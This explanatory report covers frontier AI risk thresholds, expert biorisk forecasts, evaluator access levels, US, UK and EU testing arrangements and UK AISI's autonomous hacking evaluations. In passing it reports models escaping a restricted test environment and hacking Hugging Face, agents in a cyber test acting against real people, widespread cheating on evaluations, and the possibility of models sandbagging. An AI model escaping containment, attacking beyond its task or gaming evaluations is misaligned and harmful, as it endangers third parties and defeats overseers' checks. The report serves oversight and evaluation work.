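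Whether a model meets a threshold can also depend on how the threshold is worded. Anthropic's threshold for new weapons used to cover models that could "significantly help" the relevant attackers. In May 2026 the company replaced this with a test of whether a model could substitute for scarce experts, to more closely match the threat it was worried about. Its August risk report concluded that its models may give those attackers significant uplift but do not meet the new threshold, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Under the old wording, the same models might well have met the threshold.

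One advantage of the new wording is that "could this team manage without a world-leading specialist?" is a more definite question than "is this help significant?". Anthropic also specifies the team, which has millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes, and the harm, which is at least comparable to COVID-19. But Zvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, worried about considering only the substitution of experts, while accepting it as a reasonable main scenario. A model might, for instance, make existing specialists much faster without replacing any of them.

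The new wording still requires judgement. An outside review by MCNAIR found that Anthropic's case for placing Claude Mythos 5.1 below the threshold rested mostly on red-teaming in which the model failed to show good strategic judgement, expert-level ideas and well-calibrated technical advice. People have to decide what counts as good in each of these areas.

### Asking experts for the missing probability

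Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for obtaining and combining experts' estimates. For a release decision, it is most useful to ask experts how likely the harm is if models have a certain ability, and how likely it is if they don't. The difference is an estimate of how much the ability adds to the risk.

For *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions). The median expert gave a 0.3% chance per year of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. That estimate rose to 1.5% if a language model could match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory procedures. With safeguards on the models and mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA, it fell back to about 0.4%.

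An increase of 1.2 percentage points means 1,200 expected deaths a year, even if every such epidemic is only just large enough to count. Neither test scores nor laboratory trials can provide this kind of figure, which a government could compare with the cost of DNA screening.

Most of the experts expected models to reach the virology milestone only after 2030. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had already reached it by the time the study came out.

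The risk did not necessarily jump to 1.5% that spring. The experts had attached that figure to an event they expected in the 2030s, and they may have imagined it alongside other changes, such as cheaper laboratory automation or better defences. An expert who learned that a model had already passed might conclude that the danger had come early, or that the test was a weaker sign of danger than it had seemed. The institute would have to ask the panel again to find out which. But a government that had used the forecast to schedule its safeguards would have been years late.

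### What 272 experts estimated

The panel in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* answered a broader question about harm from AI as a whole. The 272 experts came from 37 countries, and 214 completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. They rated only risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people assessed each one. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something like democracy or privacy.

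On average, the experts estimated a 21.5% probability of catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities and 21.0% from weapons and cyberattacks if governments and companies carried on as they were. With pragmatic, cost-effective precautions, both estimates fell to 12%. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe without new precautions, and all 24 at least a 5% chance even with them.

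These numbers look much higher than the biology panel's. A yearly risk of 1.5% comes to about 7.3% over five years. But the category of weapons and cyberattacks includes autonomous weapons, and a cyberattack that cost $100 billion would count as a catastrophe even if it killed nobody. The estimates for different risks can't simply be added, because an attack with an AI-assisted bioweapon could fall under both weapons and dangerous capabilities.

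The experts also disagreed more than the averages suggest. The 95% confidence interval for weapons and cyberattacks, 15.1% to 27.5%, measures uncertainty about the panel's average, and individual estimates may be much further apart. If 80 experts on a hypothetical panel of 100 said 6% and the other 20 said 80%, the average would be 20.8%, although four-fifths of the panel thought a catastrophe unlikely. The researchers report sharp disagreement about how much probability to give to catastrophe, especially for risks with no historical record, such as misalignment and dangerous capabilities. They did not apply their consensus rule to these estimates, but they published the data, so readers can examine the spread.

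For someone deciding about a single model, the study is mainly useful as a guide to which risks to investigate. It does not estimate how much releasing that model would change the risk.

### Checking whether the experts are right

Experts are well calibrated if about one in ten of the things they call 10% likely happens. Agreement among experts doesn't show that they are well calibrated, because those who revise their answers after seeing the group's may have learned something or may have assumed that the others knew better.

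The Delphi researchers acknowledge that they recruited specialists in AI risk without requiring a record of accurate forecasts, and that people who volunteer for such a survey may be more worried than their colleagues. In earlier research on long-range forecasts, subject experts often gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters did. The Delphi researchers found their results broadly consistent with forecasting platforms, to within an order of magnitude. This is somewhat reassuring, but a difference of that size could mean 2% on one and 20% on the other.

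Waiting to see whether a large human-caused epidemic occurs would be a slow and dangerous way to test estimates of its risk. If the yearly risk is 0.3%, the chance of getting through ten years without one is 97%. If the risk is 1.5%, the chance is 86%. Ten years without an epidemic would therefore be only weak evidence for the lower estimate.

Questions that resolve sooner are a better check on experts' judgement. An organiser can ask experts what the next model will score on a virology test, or what share of novices will complete a harmless procedure with its help, and compare their answers with the results. The Brier score, a standard measure of forecast accuracy, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. If a model passes a test, an expert who gave that a 10% chance scores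 0.81 and one who gave it 60% scores 0.16. Over many questions, the organiser can see whose judgement deserves more weight.

The virology milestone was one such question, and most of the biology panel did badly on it. This is a reason to distrust their sense of how fast AI is improving. It is weaker evidence about their understanding of epidemics, which is a different skill, so an organiser should score the two separately. But no near-term question fully tests judgements about how an AI ability would affect the number of attacks, and the experts have the least evidence for those judgements.

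### Whether thresholds should be numbers

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Anthropic rewrote its framework in 2026, after this assessment, but the new weapons thresholds still don't include a probability.

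They argue for explicit limits because a company always has some tolerance for risk. If it doesn't state a limit, its choice of safeguards implies one, which outsiders can't easily examine. A stated limit also makes any later loosening visible. If Anthropic had defined its old threshold for new weapons as a doubling of an attacker's chance of success, readers could have worked out whether the new threshold was stricter or looser. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes how organisations in established risk management also decide how much risk is acceptable before they analyse it. Deciding first makes it harder to adjust the limit to suit the result.

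The objection is that the numbers would be spurious. No record of AI-assisted epidemics exists from which to calculate a rate, and a figure such as 1.5% can make a guess look like a measurement. Microsoft defends its qualitative thresholds by saying that understanding of the risks is still developing.

Anthropic's experience gives this objection some support. Its original policy called for a sixfold safety buffer between its current models and a dangerous threshold. In 2024 it dropped the figure because the science of evaluation could not support a precise buffer, and it admitted that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish one. Its current threshold for automated AI research does include a number, a doubling of the rate of AI progress, but people can dispute what that number counts just as they dispute what "significant" means. Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it meant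 progress in capabilities, not researchers' productivity, and revised the threshold again in July, conceding that it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

The objection is strong against a single figure for the probability of catastrophe but much weaker against measures of things people can count, such as the share of novices who complete a harmless procedure. Companies could set thresholds for these measures now.

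A range is a more honest estimate of the probability of harm than a single figure, and it is often precise enough. If the biology panel's estimate of the added risk were ten times too high, the expected deaths would be 120 a year instead of 1,200, and if it were ten times too low, they would be 12,000. A developer that would add a safeguard to prevent 120 deaths a year can decide without knowing which figure is right. If the developer would act at 1,200 but not at 120, its decision depends on how well calibrated the experts are, and it should publish the range and look for better evidence before release.

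## Getting access to an unreleased model

Outsiders can check a developer's claim that a model falls below a dangerous threshold only by testing the model themselves, and before release they have to get access from the developer. In the United States and Britain, the developer may refuse. A developer that agrees still has a lot of control over what the testers can find, because it negotiates the terms of access.

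### What a tester has to negotiate

Developers often keep adjusting a model until shortly before release, so outsiders usually test a checkpoint, a copy saved during training. An early checkpoint leaves more time for testing, but the finished model may be more capable than the one tested.

The tester also has to ask about safeguards, because they can hide what the model is able to do. The model may refuse to answer, or classifiers, which are separate filters, may block dangerous prompts and answers. To measure the model's capabilities, the tester needs a "helpful-only" version, which has not been trained to refuse, and a way to switch off the classifiers. Testing whether the safeguards work requires the version that customers will get.

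Inside information affects how a tester should interpret a result. A low virology score probably means the model lacks the knowledge if the developer removed virology papers from the training data, but if the papers were left in, the tester should suspect that the prompts failed to draw the knowledge out. The developer's own test results are useful for the same reason, but companies rarely share them in full. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) mentions a case in which OpenAI only attested to METR that the evaluator's findings did not contradict the company's internal ones. This was better than nothing, but METR had no way to check it against the internal results themselves.

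Evaluators often get very little time with a model. UK AISI and another evaluator, Apollo Research, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues found that evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new tests, adapt old ones or rerun those that failed. Evaluators also need enough computing, because a difficult hacking task may take a model many attempts, and a tester who can run only a few will underestimate the model.

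The developer and the testers also need to agree on who may publish the findings and what the developer may remove. The developer has good reason to remove a working method for getting around its safeguards, but embarrassment is not a good reason to remove a score. If the developer can block the whole report, readers can't conclude anything when no report appears.

Finally, the developer may change the model after the test, so the report may describe a version that nobody ever uses. The agreement can require the developer to tell the testers about later training, let them repeat a few important tests on the final version, and keep the tested version available so that others can check the result.

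### Three levels of access

In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues proposed three access levels to make access arrangements easier to compare. Each level sets how much access to the model, information about it, and time testers get. With black-box access, testers can send prompts and read the output. Grey-box access also lets them see some of the model's internal workings, and white-box access lets them see all of them. Each level includes everything in the previous one.

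| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | What a tester can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 (black-box) | Checkpoints, helpful-only versions, the model's written reasoning, and a switch for the classifiers | Training topics, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), a list of safeguards and how well they perform, and assertions about internal tests | At least 20 business days | Which dangers are easy to find |
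| AL2 (grey-box) | Extra training on the tester's own data, control over how the model picks its words, the probabilities of those words, and classifier responses | Detailed descriptions of the developer's test methods and settings | At least 20 business days | A firmer estimate of the most the model can do, and of how well the safeguards hold up |
| AL3 (white-box) | Internal calculations, custom training methods, and the classifiers themselves | Full internal reports and transcripts, and a detailed breakdown of the training data | More than 20 business days | The strongest available evidence that an ability is absent, and whether the developer's own reports are accurate |

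The deeper levels matter mostly when the model fails a test, since AL1 is enough to confirm a success. Suppose a model gives a usable answer to a dangerous question once in every 1,000 attempts. A tester with black-box access who asks 500 times has a 61% chance of never seeing that answer, but a determined attacker could keep asking. The tester would need about 3,000 attempts to cut the chance of missing it to 5%.

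At AL2 the tester can see the probability that the model assigned to each word. For a short answer, such as a choice between four options, the tester can use these probabilities to find the chance of a dangerous response without running thousands of attempts. They are less useful for a long protocol, which the model could word in countless ways.

AL2 also allows fine-tuning, which is further training on examples the tester chooses. If a helpful-only model scores 20% on laboratory troubleshooting and a little fine-tuning raises that to 70%, the first score understated what an attacker with the weights could get the model to do. If the score stays at 20% after several serious attempts at fine-tuning, the tester has much stronger evidence that the model can't do the task.

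AL3 lets the tester examine the model's internal calculations, for example to look for signs that it is deliberately underperforming. On models with published weights, researchers have used such methods to uncover harmful behaviour that prompting missed. But as of January 2026, no outside evaluator had tried them on a closed model, so their value for the most capable systems is plausible but unconfirmed. A more certain benefit of AL3 is access to documentation, including full transcripts that let the tester see whether the developer's reassuring result came from a competent test.

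Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for minor updates and models that pose low risk, AL2 for significant jumps in capability, and AL3 when a release decision depends on the outcome. But somebody has to know how big the jump is before choosing the level. A developer that uses its own tests for this is relying on the results that outsiders are supposed to check. It would be safer to start at AL2 for any new model and move down only if the first results support it.

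Deeper access carries risks. Word probabilities can reveal a model's size and design to a competitor. A helpful-only model could assist a malicious tester with a cyberattack, and someone with white-box access might be able to reconstruct parts of the model, or even its weights. Developers can reduce these risks by keeping the model on their own servers, logging what testers do and using accounts that expire. Charnock and colleagues consider AL2 "clearly within reach" today with such precautions. Companies have already provided much of it, though not all at once. OpenAI, for example, offered fine-tuning and word probabilities in 2023. AL2 looks worth the remaining risk for models near a threshold, because wrongly ruling out a capability would do the most damage there.

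### The American arrangements

The US government extended its voluntary agreements with developers in May 2026, when its testing centre, now CAISSI, was still called CAISI. The agreements cover biological and chemical weapons as well as hacking.

The following month, on 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which added a separate arrangement for hacking alone. The order gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

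A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development qualifies. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", which they choose together. These partners get the model early, partly to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. The 30 days come before the partners' access, although some accounts, such as JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*, place them before public release.

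The order rules out any mandatory licence or permit. The White House had postponed a signing ceremony planned for 21 May over concerns about American competitiveness, and it cut the proposed review period from 90 days to 30, according to the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. A White House official said the voluntary framework was complete by its deadline at the start of August (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*).

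Calling the scheme "voluntary" may understate the pressure on companies. Ropes & Gray (2026), another law firm, stressed in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* how much institutional structure supports the scheme. The government can also make requests that a company would find awkward to refuse, such as the one that led OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to trusted partners. Still, the order doesn't require developers to ask whether their models qualify.

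Thirty days is long enough for automated tests and a good deal of red-teaming, but tight for a trial with human participants. The order's narrow scope is a bigger limitation. A model that could guide a novice through a virology procedure but was poor at hacking would not qualify as a covered frontier model, so any government testing of it would depend on the testing centre's separate agreements with developers.

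The Federation of American Scientists, in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside check. There is a case for keeping the benchmark secret, since developers could train their models on a public one and attackers could learn from it. But if the NSA sets the threshold too high, it will repeatedly let dangerous models through, and only a small group of officials will be able to notice. The NSA also exploits software flaws to gather foreign intelligence, so it has its own uses for a model that finds them.

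The Federation proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors. These centres have secure facilities and take no money from the developers whose models they would assess. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. The Federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners. The order contains none, so nobody can tell why one company gets early access and another doesn't.

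These centres would be good at catching technical mistakes but less reliable at challenging the NSA's interests, because many depend on the Defense Department, which the NSA is part of. An extra assessor would also take time, and the whole review lasts 30 days at most. To save time, the centres could examine the benchmark and threshold before any model arrives and check a sample of the NSA's decisions afterwards.

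### Britain's dispute with Washington

UK AISI has tested leading models before release since 2023, but only because the companies let it. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until the US government had tested them. Politico first reported the request and a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the institute, saying that only a set of American organisations could use it. This was the second time in a month that the company had declined to submit a model, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute* (Kelly, 2026).

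A senior American official told Politico that the aim was to secure US systems before sharing the models with partners. This makes some sense for a model that is good at finding software flaws, because each organisation that holds it before the flaws are fixed is another place it could leak from. But British hospitals and banks run much of the same software, so they need warning of the flaws too.

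Testing in sequence also takes longer. If UK AISI wanted 20 business days and could start only after a 30-day American review, the two would take about 58 calendar days. A developer in a hurry would probably release the model before the British testers had finished, and so without a second opinion, which is most useful while there is still time to act on it. The two institutes have tested models together before, and joint testing would avoid most of the delay.

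The White House reportedly changed its mind within weeks. On 11 October the Telegraph wrote that American developers could again give the institute early access. Neither the Trump administration nor the companies had responded to Reuters when The Straits Times published *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), so the only evidence of the reversal is the Telegraph's report. Even if that report is accurate, the episode showed that the US government could interrupt British testing with a request, and that the British government then had no legal way to get the models.

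In November, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee praised UK AISI's work in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) but pointed out that the institute is not a regulator. The MPs wrote that, while cooperation is voluntary, the government can't be sure of seeing a new model before its release or of hearing about incidents, and nothing need happen when it and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

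The lack of statutory powers for model access is one of ten gaps they identified. Others include the lack of independent verification of safety claims, safety evidence before release, and powers to restrict or halt deployment. A right to test a model achieves little if nobody can act on the result. The committee suggested that Britain may need five approaches together: targeted regulation, a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse, and an international convention.

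Ministers have been cautious. In a September letter to the committee's chair, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026), wrote that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". By December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, was warning that a British AI law could cut the country off from the newest models, according to *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'* (Constantin, 2026).

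This is a serious objection, because most leading developers are based in the United States and China. Parliament could not easily force an American company to hand over a model that it doesn't sell in Britain. It could make testing a condition of selling in Britain, but a company might then launch there late or not at all. UK AISI would also risk some of the goodwill it depends on. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes it as already treading a delicate path while calls for regulation grow.

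But Britain had no such law in September and still lost access. The present arrangement works when the companies and the US government both want it to. A legal duty that applied only to models on sale in Britain would make UK AISI's position more secure in ordinary times, though it probably wouldn't have helped with Mythos 5.1. Britain would have more bargaining power if it acted with other countries, because developers would be reluctant to leave their combined market. The committee is now gathering evidence on how Britain could secure a global convention on AI safety during its G20 presidency in 2027.

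### What the law requires in Europe and the United States

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including through adversarial testing. It also gives the European Commission power to demand access to the models and run its own evaluations. Companies can sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as a way of showing that they comply with the Act. The Code commits them to hiring outside testers, which the Act itself does not require.

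Signatories to the code commit to having "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test their models. They are exempt if the model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if they have looked for a qualified evaluator without finding one. Under the code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. The code also provides for outside testing to continue after release, on versions of the model with the fewest safeguards.

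The code is vaguer about the depth of access, which must be "appropriate". This can mean best practice, the state of the art, or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues match these standards to AL1, AL2 and AL3, and regard AL1 as the minimum a signatory must provide, though they acknowledge that the code can be interpreted differently. The European minimum of 20 business days is about as long as the American maximum of 30 calendar days, so a developer could satisfy both by letting the two sets of testers work at the same time.

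California's SB 53 requires large developers to disclose their use of outside evaluators but does not require them to use any. They must publish how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and, when they release a new model, report to what extent, if any, outside evaluators were involved. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule.

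Illinois's SB 315 adds an annual independent audit of whether a large developer has complied with the law. This is useful, but an auditor can confirm that a company followed its published procedure without testing a model. If the procedure calls for a weak test, the company will pass the audit by running that test.

### Working inside the company

These arrangements all focus on the model, and most are designed as if the danger begins at release. But in July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a restricted environment during internal testing and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Outsiders with a few weeks of online access to the models would have learned little about the monitoring and security controls that failed.

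An embedded assessment is meant to cover this gap. Independent evaluators work inside the company, usually in its offices, with access to systems, staff and documents much like an employee's. Inspectors already work this way in nuclear power and banking. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR carried out the first such assessment of a frontier developer at Anthropic in March 2026, and that the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since committed to hosting more.

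Working on site can make evaluators' access deeper and safer. They use the company's own computers in a secure room, so the developer needn't expose its systems over the internet. They can also question the people who built a safeguard and follow up when an answer doesn't fit what they have seen. But they may overhear plans unrelated to the assessment. Charnock and colleagues recommend supervision, limits on what evaluators may take away, and a waiting period before they can join a competitor. Some senior US bank examiners, for instance, must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they have supervised.

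The value of an embedded assessment depends on its terms. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, had six days on site at OpenAI to investigate the Hugging Face incident. They had far more access than an ordinary outside tester, but they couldn't check some of the most important evidence themselves. They could not query the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data, and there was so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

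Charnock and colleagues identify seven choices that the two sides have to make:

- what the evaluators may examine
- how they gather information
- how long they stay
- when they come, and whether they can arrive unannounced
- which terms protect their access, independence and legal position
- how much they publish
- whom they can alert to a serious problem

They recommend starting with how a company monitors and restricts its internal AI agents, and whether its models behave as intended. Evaluators should have the same access as employees who do similar work, and a company that refuses a request should explain why. Because a company's systems keep changing, the assessment should be continuous, with a detailed public report at least every quarter. The company could remove sensitive information from the report but not unfavourable findings, and the evaluators would say whether the cuts affected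 their conclusions.

An exit clause, one of the protections for developers that Charnock and colleagues mention, would undo much of this because it could let a company withdraw before the findings are published. Suppose ten companies host assessments, three go badly, and those three companies withdraw. The public would see seven good reports and might conclude that the industry was doing well. If a company insists on such a clause, the evaluators should at least be free to disclose that the company used it.

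Developers have legitimate worries about legal exposure. An American court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach, and an evaluator's notes could end up in a lawsuit in the same way. While assessments remain voluntary, only companies that agree to them take on this risk, which puts careful developers at a disadvantage. This is a reason to require assessments of every frontier developer.

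Evaluators who continuously assess a company's models may, after months alongside its staff, come to share their assumptions, and may not want to antagonise people they see every day. Rotating the evaluators would help, but few organisations can do this work. Stationing teams at several companies could also take people away from testing models before release. So for the next year or two, it may be more realistic to keep a small permanent team at each company and add people after an incident or before a major release.

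An evaluator who finds a serious problem days before a release needs to know whom to tell. Charnock and colleagues recommend going first to a named senior employee, then to the board or another oversight body, and eventually to a government agency if the company still doesn't act. In Britain, the agency could receive the warning, but the Commons committee found that the government lacks the power to halt the release.

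## Measuring capability with automated tests

Once evaluators have access to a model, they usually start with automated tests. These are easy to repeat and the same for every model, so they are the main way to compare a new model with earlier ones. The hacking tests that UK AISI ran in 2026 are a useful example because the institute publishes how many attempts each model had and how much computing power it could use.

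### Questions, short tasks and simulated attacks

The simplest test is a set of questions with known answers. UK AISI gave its biology and chemistry questions to people with PhDs or equivalent experience, who scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. Without this human baseline, a model's score of 55% in biology would look mediocre, although it would be well above the experts' score. UK AISI reports that leading models have far surpassed PhD-level expertise in biology and are catching up fast in chemistry. But a question set mainly measures knowledge, so the institute separately tests whether a model can write a laboratory protocol or work out why an experiment failed.

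Short agent tasks measure whether a model can apply its knowledge. An agent is a model connected to tools, so it can take an action, check the result and try something else. In a capture-the-flag task, the agent has to find and exploit a weakness in a computer system to retrieve a hidden piece of text called the "flag". UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the 70 tasks that the institute uses to compare models over time. The easiest 18 suit someone with a technical background but little knowledge of security. The expert level, which calls for more than ten years' experience, has only 8 tasks, so each one accounts for an eighth of that level's score.

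Simulated attacks on a cyber range, a practice network of computers, measure whether an agent can combine many skills in one long operation. Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking abilities, reports in *CyScenarioBench* that models often do well on single tasks but fail when they have to put tasks in order or recover from their own mistakes. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's model succeeded on every attempt in two of three categories of short task but averaged 59% on multi-stage scenarios.

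If an attack has 32 steps and an agent has a 95% chance of completing each one, it will complete the whole attack only 19% of the time. With a 99% chance per step, it will do so 72% of the time. This is only a rough guide, because real agents can retry a failed step, but it may explain why a modest improvement on short tasks can produce a sudden jump on a range.

### One evaluation from start to finish

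In April 2026, UK AISI reported on Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had made available only to selected organisations. Among other things, the institute wanted to know whether the model could take over a company's network without human help. Short tasks couldn't test this, so the institute also used a longer test called The Last Ones. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes it as a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover.

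The range has about 20 computers in four sections, and the agent starts with access to the network. The range's builders included a route to the end, so they know that the attack is possible. If it were impossible, they could learn nothing about the agent from its failure.

The test environment also has to contain the agent. In August, UK AISI disclosed that agents in one of its cyber tests had taken sustained action against real people, using internet access that the institute had provided because real attackers have it. The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, and by October it had tightened internet access, begun monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered their design, according to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). These precautions were necessary, but an evaluator should check how they affect the score, because an agent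 that can't download a common tool may fail where a real attacker would succeed.

Next, evaluators use a scaffold to connect the model to its tools, such as a command line and a way to run programs. A long attempt produces more text than a model can handle at once, so the scaffold may replace the older part with a summary. If the summary leaves out a password that the model found earlier, the model may fail for a reason that has little to do with its hacking ability.

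The computing budget limits how long the agent can keep going. Evaluators often measure it in tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model reads and writes. UK AISI allowed 100 million tokens for each attempt on The Last Ones. An attempt of that length cost roughly $85 with Anthropic's earlier models Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6.

Because a model can respond differently each time, one attempt is weak evidence of its reliability. UK AISI gave Mythos Preview ten attempts and scored each by the number of steps completed. The model completed the full attack in three and averaged 22 steps across all ten. Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16. The step count helps distinguish between models that never finish, since one that regularly reaches step 30 is much closer to a takeover than one that stops at step 3.

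UK AISI also tested Mythos Preview on its short tasks. The model had five attempts at each practitioner and expert task, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and succeeded 73% of the time at expert level. No model had completed any expert task before April 2025.

After scoring, evaluators read transcripts, which record what the agent wrote, the commands it ran and their output. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* points out that a pass rate doesn't show how an agent succeeded. Software faults can also affect the result. UK AISI has found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations, so evaluators have to check that the agent completed the task without cheating.

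Knowing where an agent stopped can change how evaluators interpret its failure. Mythos Preview could not complete a second range, Cooling Tower, which tests attacks on operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. The model got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the test provided little evidence about its ability to attack industrial systems.

Finally, evaluators compare the result with human performance. UK AISI estimates that an expert would need about 20 hours to complete The Last Ones. It timed human experts on more than a third of its short tasks and used estimates for the rest. A model that completes a 20-hour attack is not necessarily as capable as the expert overall, because models fail at some tasks that people do quickly and complete others that people find hard.

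### How newer models did

The institute soon tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and a later checkpoint of Mythos Preview. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the new checkpoint completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten, while GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in three of ten.

In July, the institute and its American counterpart tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shortly before its weights were due to become public. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) rated it well below the leading American models, which reached step 28.5 on average, compared with step 17 for Kimi K3. But Kimi K3 completed the attack once in ten attempts. The average matters more for comparing companies, but that single success matters a great deal when deciding whether to publish the weights,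 because a user whose attempt failed could run the model again.

By then The Last Ones was becoming too easy for the best models, so UK AISI spent five months building Zero Energy with the security firm SpecterOps. The new range has stronger security controls and no planted attack route. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both models solved it in every completed run. The times and costs below come from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

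| Range | Model | Complete attacks | Other results |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | 3 of 10 | 22 of 32 steps on average |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later checkpoint | 6 of 10 | Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | All attempts successful on five of the six longest short tasks |
| The Last Ones | Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 | Step 17 on average |
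| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None | An older OpenAI model |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | Median of 42.6 hours and $429 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | Median of 15.4 hours and $168 |

The fastest GPT-6.2 Astra run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. UK AISI said the results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models meet its Critical threshold for cyber capability.

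The Zero Energy results need some qualification. UK AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so an ordinary customer would not get the same help. No security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The figure for GPT-6 Astra covers only runs that finished. It is fair to leave out runs that crashed, but runs that used up their time or budget should count as failures.

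Even so, this is a large advance in about seven months. In April, the best model completed an attack on a weakly defended network in fewer than half its attempts, using a route the designers had left for it. By November, a model reliably found its own route through a harder network.

### Why more computing changes the score

A model may fail a test because of a poor prompt, a missing tool or a small budget, so evaluators treat its score as a lower bound on its ability. The budget matters more than many of them had assumed.

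Until late 2025, extra computing rarely changed the result, because models lost track of the task or repeated the same mistake. Newer models can use it to recover. In UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a study with Irregular published in March 2026, recent models benefited from budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. They solved about 8% of UK AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The average run at the higher limit cost around $10, which is unlikely to deter an attacker.

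In that study, each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. The institute gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. That is between four and five doublings, each adding a little over five points. A developer that stopped at 2 million tokens might wrongly conclude that the model was well below a dangerous threshold.

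Small token budgets understate what models can do on long tasks in particular. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* found that the computing an agent needs rises roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. No model the institute tested could complete The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens, so with a limit of 10 million, even the models capable of finishing would have failed.

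The budget also changes how fast AI appears to be improving. UK AISI measures progress with a time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model can complete with 80% reliability. In February 2026 it estimated that the horizon for hacking tasks had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, down from its November 2025 estimate of eight months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend.

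Those estimates allowed only 2.5 million tokens per task. When the institute raised the limit to 50 million, the horizon of the leading models rose from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours, and the trend for models released over the past year became about 60% steeper. If the horizon doubled every five months under the lower limit, a trend 60% steeper would double it about every three months. Over a year, it would grow about fourteenfold instead of fivefold. A government that planned its defences around the trend measured at the lower limit could have far less time than it thought.

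The 14-hour estimate is uncertain. In May, the longest task in the suite took 12 hours, and only six took eight hours or more, so the estimate relies partly on extending a curve beyond the available tasks. The direction of the effect is more certain because it also appears in the success rates themselves.

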